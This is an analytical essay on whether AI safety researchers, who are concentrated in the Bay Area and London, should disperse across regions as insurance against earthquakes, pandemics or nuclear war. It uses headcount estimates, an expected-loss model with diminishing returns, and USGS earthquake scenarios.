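# Spreading AI safety researchers across regions as insurance against a regional catastrophe

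## The argument and where the researchers are

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is small, and much of the work happens in and around San Francisco. Some people in the field worry that if most researchers live in one metropolitan area, a single earthquake, pandemic or nuclear strike there could kill most of them, drive them from their homes or stop their work for a year. They conclude that researchers should live further apart and accept the drawbacks, much as a household pays for fire insurance.

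Technical AI safety researchers try to work out what goes on inside AI models (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, and develop training methods meant to make models behave as people want (alignment). Policy researchers draft standards, advise governments and study how countries might regulate AI. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London have safety teams. Non-profits and university groups do much of the remaining work, and a few governments have set up bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute. San Francisco, Berkeley and London have the largest groups, with smaller ones in Oxford, Cambridge, Boston, Washington, Brussels, Montreal, Prague and Beijing.

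A hub is a metropolitan area where many AI safety researchers and organisations work near one another. The San Francisco Bay Area counts as one hub, since San Francisco and Berkeley are only 13 miles apart. Dispersal means having researchers live and work permanently in several separate regions, so leaving a hub for two weeks during a crisis does not count. Moving from San Francisco to its suburbs does not count either, because the suburbs face the same earthquake risk and depend on the same airports. A regional catastrophe is an event that kills, displaces or stops the work of many people in one metropolitan area. An earthquake that closed offices and made thousands of homes unsafe for a year would qualify even if nobody died.

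### How many researchers, and in which cities

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, gives the most detailed headcount. Its author listed AI safety organisations and estimated the staff at each from its website, which gave about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time jobs count as one) in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400 for both kinds of work together. No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist, but if the post's growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest held, the total would now be about 1,400.

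These are people employed at organisations that the author recognised as doing AI safety work, so they don't include everyone who does it. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to the post that its list gave the centre 10 technical staff when the number was closer to 18, and that it left out many Chinese groups. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge replied that the list overcounted that centre, since perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant questions.

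Conference papers suggest that the undercount is the bigger error. A language model read the title and abstract of all 11,979 papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and classified 999 as being about AI safety. The people who ran this exercise could retrieve the full text of 954 of these, and found a tie to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150. So a list of AI safety organisations probably misses most of the people now publishing safety papers at these conferences.

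No reliable count of jobs by city exists. Assigning each organisation on the 2025 list to the city of its main office gives a rough count, rounded here to the nearest five jobs.

| Hub | Technical | Policy and other | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 275 | 65 | 30% |
| London, Oxford and Cambridge | 130 | 145 | 25% |
| Brussels | 0 | 50 | 4% |
| Washington | 5 | 40 | 4% |
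| Beijing | 10 | 35 | 4% |
| Boston | 35 | 0 | 3% |
| Other cities, several cities or remote | 170 | 155 | 29% |

London alone has about 200 of the 275 jobs in its row. The method is crude, since Anthropic has staff in London, Google DeepMind has researchers in California, and the list includes Apart Research twice, though its people work remotely from many places. But the broad pattern is probably right. The Bay Area has about 44% of the technical researchers and only 13% of the policy people, most of whom work near the governments they hope to influence.

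The 44% could be well off in either direction. The list has 40 people at Anthropic, all under interpretability, and 15 technical staff at OpenAI, which looks low for companies of their size. The true share would be 58% if the list missed 200 company researchers in San Francisco, or 33% if it missed 200 academics elsewhere. The evidence can't narrow the share of technical researchers much beyond a third to three-fifths, and the share for the whole field, including policy staff, is lower.

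*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) provides a weak check on this. It reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, found mainly through the attendance list of one 2026 conference. Of these, 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe. Academics made up 70.9%, so the sample has relatively few of the company and non-profit staff who work in California, and it provides little evidence about any one city. But even if every North American respondent had lived in the Bay Area, they would have made up less than half the sample.

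The Bay Area does stand out for how tightly its researchers cluster. Constellation, a research centre that trains people for the field and helps new organisations start, shares five floors of a downtown Berkeley office building with many others, according to its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*. Over 200 people from dozens of AI safety organisations work there each week, according to the centre's own entry in The Impact Job's employer directory, *All Employers*. The table above has 340 jobs in the whole Bay Area, though it counts full-time jobs rather than weekly attendance. A second non-profit runs another shared office in downtown Berkeley. A fire in one building could therefore interrupt a good part of the Bay Area's work, but a second building a few miles away would address that risk without anyone moving to another region.

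Journalists describe the same pattern. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, describes a "high geographic concentration in London and the Bay Area", with funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings. The article is about the risk of groupthink, not disasters. Because the field has two hubs, an earthquake in California would not stop researchers in London from working, so the field already has some of the protection that supporters of dispersal want.

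### Early statements of the argument

The argument developed on two internet forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, because the communities around them helped build the field. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money and work do the most good. Its donors, above all Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), fund much of the AI safety work outside AI companies, according to Transformer. The rationalist community gathers around LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many of today's researchers say his writings brought them into the field.

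The most direct early statement is a comment beneath a guide to preparing for nuclear war by Adamson (2022), who lived in Berkeley at the time and last updated the guide in March of that year. The commenter doubted that people could count on getting out of a city in time. An accident, or a crisis inside North Korea with no outward signs, might start a war without any warning, and then "the Bay Area is gone in a flash". In brackets the commenter added a nudge to MIRI and to "like 3/4 of the entire alignment community" who lived there. The advice was to move permanently, either to a smaller city in a NATO country other than the United States, such as Kitchener in Ontario, or to an American town of 10,000 to 20,000 people. Even Russia, with some 1,500 deployed warheads, would in the commenter's view run through the bigger American cities before it spent one on a place like that. (Whether to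 leave only when war threatens is a separate dispute of the same year, to which *overreacting to current events can be very costly* belongs.)

The commenter gave no source for the three-quarters figure, which looks too high for the technical field as a whole, including Google DeepMind, the universities and the companies. Among the technical organisations on the 2025 list that existed by 2022, including those that have since closed, the Bay Area's share is about 45%. That calculation uses 2025 staff numbers, so it is only a rough guide to 2022. The share is around 80% among the independent non-profits in that group, excluding Apart and its remote staff. The commenter may well have been right about the people he or she had in mind, those who met at the same Berkeley offices and wrote on the same forums.

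A related idea had appeared five years earlier, though without reference to AI safety. In January 2017 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the movement had to become resistant to disasters, and asked for help estimating the chance of a war that would disrupt its organisations in the United States or Britain. One commenter, who already lived in the suburbs, suggested that other effective altruists do the same because housing was cheaper, the risk of a direct hit was lower, and commuters could work on the train. When someone asked about safer countries such as New Zealand, the commenter answered that changing countries was a large sacrifice to make for the threat of nuclear war alone, and that less demanding measures should come first.

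Another participant in the thread raised an objection that still applies. They thought that focusing on preserving the movement might miss the most important opportunities after a disaster, and suggested asking which disruptions would make it harder for anyone to cooperate on improving the world, and who was already working on those. For AI safety, this would mean that the field's survival matters only for the work it goes on to do. If a war destroyed the chip factories and data centres along with the researchers, advanced AI might be decades away, and there would be time to train new people.

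A 2022 post on the same forum about where effective altruists should build new hubs also considers great-power war. It lists nine criteria, roughly in order of importance, and war comes last, behind local culture, quality of life, visas, time zones and language. The post describes Washington, London, Paris and Berlin as especially exposed to war and Switzerland, Latin America, Australia and Africa as comparatively safe, but it still puts the Bay Area and London at the top of its list of places. Most of its case for new hubs concerns talent and access to governments. The ranking is fairly good evidence that people gave disaster little weight when choosing where to live, though the post invites readers to reorder the criteria.

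### Protecting the person, the organisation or the field

These proposals differ in what they would protect. The advice about Kitchener and about suburbs is meant to protect individuals, whatever their profession, and it would still work if everyone who followed it moved to the same place.

Protecting an organisation means keeping a particular institute going, with its staff and know-how. In a LessWrong thread about drastic ways of buying time before advanced AI arrives, one commenter suggested moving MIRI to New Zealand so that its work could continue after a nuclear war. A single relocation is enough for this, and a second office in another city with people who could take over may be too.

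Protecting the field means making sure that enough people with the right skills can keep working somewhere, whoever employs them. This can conflict with protecting individual researchers and their organisations. If every AI safety researcher moved to Kitchener, each would be safer from a nuclear attack and every organisation would stay intact, but one local disaster could stop the whole field. If half the Bay Area's researchers moved to London instead, they might be no safer as individuals, since London is a likely target in a nuclear war, and some organisations would have to split in two. But that half would still be at work after an earthquake in California.

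Protecting the field is the only reason for researchers to live apart from one another rather than simply somewhere safe. It also requires the most sacrifice. A researcher who leaves Berkeley for personal safety benefits from the move, but one who leaves to protect the field gives up nearby colleagues and may gain little safety, while the benefit goes to whoever would have depended on the research. That may be why the forum proposals mostly focus on personal safety and mention the field only in passing.

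## How the insurance calculation works

Whether dispersal is worthwhile depends on how often disasters happen, how much work each one would stop, and how much researchers lose by living apart in an ordinary year. Fire insurance pays out after a fire, but dispersal can only reduce how much work a disaster stops.

The calculation needs five quantities:

- p is the yearly probability of the event.
- s is the share of the field that works in the hub.
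- f is the fraction of the hub's capacity that the event removes.
- D is the number of years the loss lasts.
- c is the premium, meaning the share of the field's yearly output that dispersal costs.

Multiplying s by f gives the share of the field that stops working. Multiplying that by D gives the total work lost, counted in years of the whole field's output, and multiplying by p spreads it over all the years in which nothing happens. So if output is proportional to the number of researchers,

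expected loss per year = p × s × f × D

If several kinds of disaster threaten the hub and each is rare, their expected losses can be added together. Dispersal is worth paying for if it lowers the total by more than its cost, c.

The fraction of a hub's work that a disaster stops (f) and the number of years the loss lasts (D) can matter more than the disaster's probability (p), though people tend to argue about p. An event that removes everyone in a hub for ten years has an f × D of 10. An event that stops half the hub's work for three months has an f × D of 0.125, so it would have to be 80 times as likely to cause the same expected damage. D also depends on how quickly the field can train replacements. If new people steadily fill the gap over ten years, the damage is about the same as losing everyone for five years and then replacing them all at once.

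### Splitting up does not lower the average loss

The numbers here are illustrative, and later sections cover the actual probabilities of earthquakes, pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers, 600 of them in one hub, and each year there is a 0.2% chance of an event that removes all 600. The expected loss is 0.002 × 600, or 1.2 researchers a year. If each loss lasts ten years, that is 12 researcher-years, or 1.2% of the field's output in one year.

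Now suppose the 600 form three groups of 200 in different regions. Each region has the same 0.2% risk, and disasters strike the regions independently. Each group's expected loss is 0.4 researchers a year, so the total is again 1.2.

The expected loss is the same after the split, because it is the sum of the researchers' individual chances of being lost, and each of those is still 0.2%. But the chance of losing all 600 in the same year falls from one in 500 to one in 125 million, while the chance of losing at least one group of 200 rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. If losing 600 researchers is exactly three times as bad as losing 200, the field gains nothing from the split, and any premium is wasted.

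This result has two exceptions. First, moving people to a safer region reduces the expected loss. If 200 of the 600 moved to a region with half the risk, the expected loss would fall by 0.001 × 200, or 0.2 researchers a year. That benefit comes from the new region's safety and would be the same if all 200 moved there together. Second, spreading people out helps by itself, but only if large losses are worse per person than small ones.

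### Diminishing returns make large losses worse per person

When research has diminishing returns, each additional researcher adds less than the one before, so losing many researchers reduces output by more per person lost than losing a few. Economists usually write output as the number of researchers raised to some power. With an exponent of 1, output is proportional to the number of researchers. With an exponent of 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to double its output.

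If output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, losing 100 of 1,000 researchers cuts output by 5.1%, or 0.051% per person lost. Losing 600 cuts it by 36.8%, or 0.061% per person, and losing 900 cuts it by 0.076% per person. The loss per person therefore rises slowly with the size of the disaster. With diminishing returns, losing 600 researchers also does less damage than the 60% in the proportional calculation, because the 400 who remain were doing the most valuable work or can switch to it.

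In the illustration, if the loss lasts ten years, the single hub has an expected loss of 0.002 × 10 × 36.8%, or about 0.74% of one year's output per year. Removing the risk entirely would therefore be worth 0.74%, while splitting the hub into three equally exposed groups saves only about 0.10%. Losing one group of 200 cuts output by 10.6%, but this is about three times as likely as the original disaster, so the expected loss is still 0.63%.

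Splitting into more than two groups would add little benefit. However many groups the 600 researchers form, the expected loss can't fall below about 0.60%, because once every possible loss is small, each person lost adds the same 0.05%. Splitting can reduce the expected loss by at most about 0.14 percentage points, and two groups already achieve 0.08 of that.

Under the square-root calculation, dispersal breaks even if it makes each of the 600 researchers 0.34% less productive, a loss of about seven hours in a 2,000-hour working year. A few extra flights would take that long. Moving them to places with no risk at all would justify a loss of about 49 hours each, or six working days.

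The saving depends heavily on the hub's share of researchers. If all 1,000 were in one place, splitting them into three groups would save 0.90% a year, nine times as much as in the illustration, because a catastrophe there would otherwise leave no one to carry on the work. With 30% in the hub, roughly the Bay Area's share of the whole field, the same split saves only 0.02%. The 60% in the illustration is near the top of the plausible range even for technical researchers alone.

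### A shorter horizon shrinks the benefit

Ten years may be too long a value for D. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If AI systems took over most safety research soon after that, losing a researcher today would reduce output for perhaps three years. With D at three, removing the risk is worth 0.22% of a year's output per year, and splitting into three groups is worth 0.03%. Splitting then breaks even at two hours a year instead of seven.

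Even that figure is too high if the three years end on a fixed date. A disaster in the final year would prevent at most one year of work, and a disaster at a random time would prevent a year and a half on average, which lowers the value of splitting to about 0.015% a year. But the calculation treats every year's output as equally valuable, so someone who shortens D because they think the next three years of safety research matter far more than the following seven should also give those three years more weight.

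### How strongly returns diminish in practice

The square root is a convenient assumption with some theory behind it. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026) modeled researchers who each have a level of knowledge and take turns at random moments. Anyone at the frontier uses a turn to push it forward by one step, and everyone else uses it to catch up with the frontier. In this model, the frontier's speed provably grows with the square root of the community's size. By the paper's formula, when there are 1,000 researchers, only about one turn in forty moves the frontier, and the rest are spent catching up.

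The model is deliberately simple, and the researchers in it always know what everyone else knows. In a second version, they don't know who is ahead and copy colleagues at random, so progress has a maximum speed that adding researchers can't raise. Real fields fall somewhere between the two versions, and unlike in the model, people work on separate problems.

Economists have estimated the exponent from data, mostly by comparing patents or productivity with research spending or numbers of researchers. They call the diminishing returns "stepping on toes", because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the existing estimates and found an average of around 0.2, which means very strong diminishing returns. They also found some publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured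 research by labour, the relevant input here. Estimates in the studies listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) range from 0.10 to 0.85, with Porter and Stern alone reporting 0.20 to 0.85 depending on the method.

Part of the spread comes from a second effect that is hard to separate from the first. Ideas may get harder to find over time, however many people are looking. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, calculated that keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Crowding or the exhaustion of easy ideas could explain this increase. Only crowding matters for dispersal, because a disaster reduces the number of researchers without changing how hard the remaining ideas are to find.

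Recent work on AI research has the same problem. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that his data can identify the exponent only jointly with other quantities, including how quickly ideas get harder to find. A combined figure that fits an exponent of 0.5 fits an exponent of 1 equally well if ideas get harder to find twice as fast. Chan and colleagues quote central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort in three areas of AI, but these are also combined figures, not estimates of the exponent alone.

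Forecasters therefore assume a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses three-quarters for the economy as a whole. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about an AI company with far fewer staff, assumes about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Those two figures are guesses, but it makes sense that the value falls as a group grows, since people in a small group duplicate less of each other's work. This suggests that a field of about 1,000 people belongs towards the upper end of the range.

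A different method gives a lower number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. The paper quotes an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training AI models. If that estimate applies, 1% more researchers would add about a third of 1% to research effort, with computing power held fixed. A disaster would then do less damage to research than it seems, because the survivors could use the computers of those who died. But the estimate is for companies that train large models, and much safety research needs far less computing power.

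Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's human researchers. An exponent of 0.2 would leave 63% of the output, which is not a dramatic slowdown, while 0.5 would leave 32% and 0.75 would leave 18%. So Chan and colleagues seem to have a higher exponent in mind than the average that Sequeira and Neves found, though this is only an informal check.

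Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that how far research can be done in parallel has "barely been studied". He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measuring how progress grows. *AIRA_2* (2026) comes close to this with teams of AI agents that do machine-learning research, and its formula for performance as a function of team size and running time fits the results closely. But the formula requires gains to shrink and caps the score at 100, so the close fit is little evidence of how strong diminishing returns are among human researchers.

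The answer makes little difference to the value of splitting. The table repeats the illustration with other exponents. Its figures are annual and expressed as percentages of one year's output.

| Exponent | Removing the risk, ten-year loss | Three groups, ten-year loss | Removing the risk, three-year loss | Three groups, three-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
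| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

The value of splitting peaks at about 0.10% for exponents slightly below 0.5, so the square root is nearly the best case for dispersal. Splitting helps less with a higher exponent because a large loss is then hardly worse per person than a small one, and less with a lower exponent because the 400 researchers outside the hub then produce almost as much as the full 1,000 did. The value of removing the risk depends much more on the exponent, which is another reason to care more about how safe the new places are than about how many there are.

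The formula does not include a minimum size below which a field stops functioning. If 400 researchers were too few to train students, run conferences or keep key organisations open, the loss would be larger than the formula gives with any exponent, and splitting the field would be worth more.

### When people produce more by being together

The calculation assumes that three groups of 200 produce as much as one group of 600 in an ordinary year, but they may produce less. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training teams of AI agents, compares its teams with cities and notes that wages and patents in cities grow faster than population, with an exponent of about 1.15. With that exponent, a city twice the size produces 11% more per head.

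If the same rule held for groups of researchers, three groups of 200 would produce 15% less than one group of 600 every year, with or without a disaster. A 0.2% yearly chance of losing the single hub for ten years would reduce its average output by only 2%. Concentrating the researchers would therefore produce considerably more on average, even if the three smaller sites were perfectly safe. Three perfectly safe sites would break even only if the hub's yearly chance of disaster reached about 1.5%, or about 5% if the loss lasted only three years.

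Researchers may be more productive near colleagues even if the field as a whole has diminishing returns because it duplicates work. If the 600 become 15% less productive in a field whose output follows the square root, the field's output falls by 4.7% a year, while the split saves 0.10%.

The 15% is probably too high for AI safety researchers. The city figures describe whole populations, and a researcher who moves from San Francisco to London is still in a large city. Video calls and shared documents also preserve some of the benefit of being close together. But splitting is worthwhile only if the premium is tiny, so even a small fraction of the city effect would rule it out. The section on the drawbacks of living apart covers the measured benefits of working close together.

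### When one disaster hits both cities

The calculations so far also treat disasters in different places as unrelated, but a war could strike several cities on the same day, and a pandemic can reach every large city within weeks. Losses that tend to happen together are called correlated losses, and they reduce the benefit of splitting.

Suppose two cities have 300 researchers each and a 0.2% yearly risk each, with a ten-year loss and the square-root rule. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both cities in the same year is one in 250,000, and splitting saves about 0.08% of a year's output per year compared with a single hub of 600. If the whole risk instead comes from one war that would destroy both cities or neither, the yearly chance of losing all 600 people is 0.2%, the same as with a single hub, so splitting saves nothing.

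In most real cases, the cities share some but not all of their risk. If half of each city's risk comes from a war that would hit both and half from local disasters, the saving is about 0.04%. The saving shrinks in proportion to the share of risk the cities have in common. When output is proportional to the number of researchers, correlation doesn't change the expected loss, because splitting them up saves nothing even if the risks are independent.

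A second city therefore insures only against dangers it doesn't share with the first. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London avoids the earthquake risk but is still exposed to nuclear war.

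## Earthquakes and pandemics

### How likely a large Bay Area earthquake is

In September 2026 the US Geological Survey (USGS) put the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the Bay Area within the next 30 years at 74.1%. Its previous forecast was 72% (Aagaard, Blair and colleagues, *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, 2016). The odds rose because stress has kept building on the faults without a major earthquake to release it (ABC News, *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

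The Hayward Fault runs along the east side of the bay, through Berkeley and Oakland. It and the Rodgers Creek Fault to its north have a combined 34.3% chance of a large earthquake within 30 years, the highest in the region. The chance for the stretch under Berkeley alone must be somewhat lower, since some of those earthquakes would strike further north, towards Santa Rosa. *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (Quarnstrom, 2026) gives a 25.5% chance, up from 21.9%, for the San Andreas Fault, which passes just south of San Francisco.

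The insurance calculation uses yearly probabilities. If the chance is the same every year, 74.1% over 30 years is about 4.4% a year for the region. The equivalent figures are about 1.4% for the Hayward and Rodgers Creek faults and 1.0% for the San Andreas. All three are far higher than the 0.2% in the earlier illustration, but most earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 would do much less harm than the disaster assumed there, which removed everyone in the hub for ten years.

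Stronger earthquakes are rarer. The 2014 forecast gave the whole region a 51% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or greater in 30 years and a 20% chance of one of 7.5 or greater, according to *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, a blog essay by elmerdata. That is about 2.4% and 0.7% a year.

### What a magnitude 7.0 earthquake would do

USGS and its partners developed the HayWired scenario, which details what would follow a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault. The earthquake starts under Oakland on a weekday afternoon and breaks about 52 miles of the fault. The shaking is worst in the cities between Richmond and Fremont, including Berkeley, and in places the two sides of the fault move more than six feet past each other. USGS's 2018 fact sheet, *The HayWired Earthquake Scenario*, gives the main estimates.

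| Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths from building damage | 800 |
| Deaths from fires | Hundreds more |
| Injuries from building damage | 18,000 |
| People needing rescue from collapsed buildings | More than 2,500 |
| Households displaced by building damage | About 77,000 |
| Households displaced, counting fires and utility outages | Up to 152,000 (about 411,000 people) |
| Fires from gas and electrical faults | More than 400 |
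| Floor space burned | Equal to more than 52,000 houses |
| Loss of water in the East Bay | Six weeks for many, up to six months for some |

Some published summaries put the injuries at 16,000 instead of 18,000. Both figures come from USGS. Its engineering study attributes 16,000 injuries to shaking alone, while the 18,000 also includes injuries from liquefaction, in which wet, sandy ground behaves like a liquid.

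Water service would return much more slowly in Alameda and Contra Costa counties, which include Berkeley and Oakland, than in San Francisco. After a week, the two counties would have 30% of service back and San Francisco would have 67%. Restoring full service would take 210 days in the two counties and 30 days in San Francisco.

Offices could stay shut for much longer than that. USGS estimates that older steel-framed office towers in downtown Oakland and San Francisco could be unusable for as long as ten months. Even if every building in the region met the current code, 0.4% could collapse, 5% could be unsafe to enter and 19% could have restricted use. An average office would then have about a one-in-four chance of closing at least in part, and the risk would be higher in Berkeley, where the shaking would be among the strongest.

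A San Andreas earthquake would hit the San Francisco side of the bay harder than a Hayward earthquake would. In *Labor market risks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake*, Chung (2025) matched the addresses of Bay Area employers to USGS shaking maps. Chung found that a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on the Hayward Fault would expose 44.7% of the region's jobs to shaking strong enough for moderate damage, and one on the San Andreas would expose 61.9%. The San Andreas may therefore be the bigger worry for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco, even though it is less likely to rupture. Chung cautions that many of these jobs are done from home, so the figures probably overstate the disruption.

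### How many researchers would die

The scenario's 800 deaths in a region of more than 7 million people are about one in 8,750. At that rate, the expected number of deaths among the 600 researchers in the earlier illustration would be 0.07. Fires might double that. Researchers in Berkeley and Oakland would also face a higher risk than average, but even if their risk were five times the average, the expected number, with the doubling for fires, would be only about 0.7.

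The 1906 earthquake wrecked about half of San Francisco's buildings and killed more than 3,000 people, according to an article in the magazine Works in Progress. About 400,000 people lived there, so roughly one in 130 died. At the same rate, four or five of the hub's 600 researchers would die, or less than 1%. Buildings are much stronger now, but about 35 million people live where the largest West Coast earthquakes last struck, compared with 550,000 at the time, according to the same article.

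An average can obscure the risk that a single building full of researchers might collapse, which matters for a tightly clustered field. More than 200 people work in Constellation's Berkeley offices each week. If that building has the 0.4% chance of collapse that USGS gives for buildings that meet the current code, the yearly chance that an earthquake on the Hayward Fault brings it down is about one in 18,000. The chance that this happens during office hours, when most of them would be inside, is about one in 75,000. An older building might be ten times as likely to collapse, which would raise the office-hours risk to about one in 7,500 and is a reason to check a building's structure before signing a lease.

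### How long the work would stop

Since an earthquake would kill few researchers, if any, nearly all of the loss would come from interrupted work. In a second HayWired fact sheet, published in 2021, USGS estimated that restoring phone and internet service would take days to weeks, electric power weeks, and gas, water and highway bridges months. Some East Bay stations of BART, the regional railway, would take years. More than half a million employees, 14% of those in the nine counties around the bay, would have damage to their home or workplace, or lose access to their workplace or to services near home.

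The closest real cases are universities hit by earthquakes. The University of Canterbury closed for about three weeks after the Christchurch earthquake of February 2011, which killed 185 people, and then held classes in tents. Tohoku University in Sendai, Japan, started its academic year about a month late after the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011. California State University, Northridge, very close to the epicentre of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in January 1994, reopened four weeks later with hundreds of trailers for classrooms. Stanford had about $160 million of damage from the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and was teaching again within days, although one wing of its main library stayed shut for ten years. Berkeley was further from the epicentre and had little damage.

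These closures lasted between a few days and about a month, but they ended when teaching resumed. Universities hurry to restart teaching because students are waiting, while a laboratory with broken equipment can take much longer to recover. Few studies have directly measured how much research output falls after an earthquake.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2021), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied smaller disasters, following scientists whose laboratories suffered fires, explosions or floods. Those who lost specialised equipment or materials built up over years published substantially less, and the drop persisted. Those who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly. Most AI safety researchers belong in the second group, since they work on laptops and rent computing power from data centres that are often in other states. Their code and data would survive the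 loss of an office, so they are likely to recover faster than chemists or biologists at the same university.

As a rough estimate based on these cases, suppose everyone in the hub loses a full month, and the 14% with damaged homes or workplaces then work at half speed for another six months. That adds up to about 0.12 years of the hub's output. At the Hayward Fault's 1.4% a year, the expected loss is about 0.17% of the hub's output, or a little over three hours a year for each researcher. The field's expected loss is 0.10% of a year's output if the hub has 60% of the field, and 0.05% if it has 30%.

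In a pessimistic version, everyone loses three months and a fifth of the hub loses another year, an average of 0.45 years per researcher. Adding the San Andreas raises the yearly chance to 2.4%, so the expected loss is about 22 hours a year for each researcher. This surely overstates the risk, because it treats every earthquake above magnitude 6.7 on either system as a catastrophe for the whole hub, and the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake was far from a catastrophe for Berkeley.

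A researcher who moves from Berkeley to a place without earthquakes gains between three and 22 hours of expected work a year, probably near the low end. Some of that work would otherwise have been delayed rather than lost. The gain depends on moving somewhere with little earthquake risk, such as London. Britain's largest recorded earthquake, in 1931, had a magnitude of about 6 and struck under the North Sea. Seattle doesn't qualify, because the Cascadia fault off the Pacific Northwest coast has a 10% to 15% chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake within 50 years, according to elmerdata.

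Relocating researchers temporarily after an earthquake is a cheaper way to get most of this benefit. A researcher whose home is unsafe can fly to London or Boston and work there for two months if an organisation there has spare desks. This costs money only if the earthquake happens, whereas living apart has drawbacks every year. Leaving would be hardest in the first week or two, when roads and airports may close and fuel would be scarce, but people would be looking after their families and neighbours then, wherever their colleagues lived.

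An earthquake could do lasting damage to the hub itself. USGS estimates that the region would lose almost half a million jobs and could take more than five years to return to its earlier growth path, or nearly a decade in Alameda County. It warns that large businesses might leave and slow the recovery. If AI companies moved away after an earthquake, safety researchers would probably follow them, and the field would lose some of the advantages of clustering until it formed a new hub. Spreading researchers out now would give up the same advantages earlier, whether or not an earthquake happened.

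### Who has made the earthquake argument

Nobody seems to have published a developed argument that AI safety researchers should live apart because of earthquakes. *The rationalist community's location problem*, a 2020 LessWrong post about where the community should live, gives natural disasters one short sentence. When MIRI was looking for a new location during the pandemic, one commenter argued that it should give extra weight to disasters that could take out the whole institute. But that exchange was about tsunamis and earthquakes at a possible site in Washington State, and it concerned MIRI rather than the field as a whole.

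The essay by elmerdata comes closest to the subject. Elmerdata notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in earthquake country and that Anthropic has been expanding its offices there, but uses the earthquake as an analogy for how Silicon Valley lives with the risks of AI. Elmerdata thinks staying is the right response to the earthquake risk itself, because abandoning northern California would be "a far larger catastrophe than the one being avoided".

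The new forecast probably won't change many minds. The essay describes an experiment by Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu, who gave 750 Bay Area residents different probabilities of a major earthquake, including 20% and 70%. The probability people were given did not affect how much risk they thought they faced or whether they meant to prepare. This may explain why the forum debates focus on nuclear war and give little attention to earthquakes, even though earthquake odds are well known and much easier to estimate. The calculation above suggests that this neglect does little harm, at least when choosing a city.

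### Pandemics reach every hub

Unlike an earthquake, a pandemic soon reaches connected cities however far apart they are. The Bay Area and Britain announced their first confirmed Covid-19 cases on the same day, 31 January 2020. By 11 March, when the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, 114 countries had cases. For a field with hubs in California and England, losses from a pandemic would be almost fully correlated, so splitting researchers between the two would give little protection.

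COVID-19 death rates varied widely from place to place. The table gives approximate figures from Johns Hopkins University's count, which ended in March 2023.

| Place | Reported Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | 130 |
| Alameda County (Berkeley and Oakland) | 130 |
| Washington, DC | 200 |
| Massachusetts | 350 |
| New York City | Over 500 |
| Mississippi | 450 |
| United States | 340 |
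| United Kingdom | 330 |
| Australia | 75 |
| New Zealand | 50 |

The Bay Area had a lower COVID-19 death rate than any other large American hub, and a lower one than much of the countryside. Mississippi, which has no large city, had a death rate more than three times San Francisco's. Across the United States, rural areas had higher death rates than metropolitan ones, mainly because their residents were older, in poorer health and less likely to be vaccinated. A healthy young researcher who moved from Berkeley to a small town in 2019 would not have faced the town's average risk, but would not have benefited from its lower density either.

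Choosing a safe country in advance would also have been hard. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries by how well they had prepared for epidemics, put the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th.

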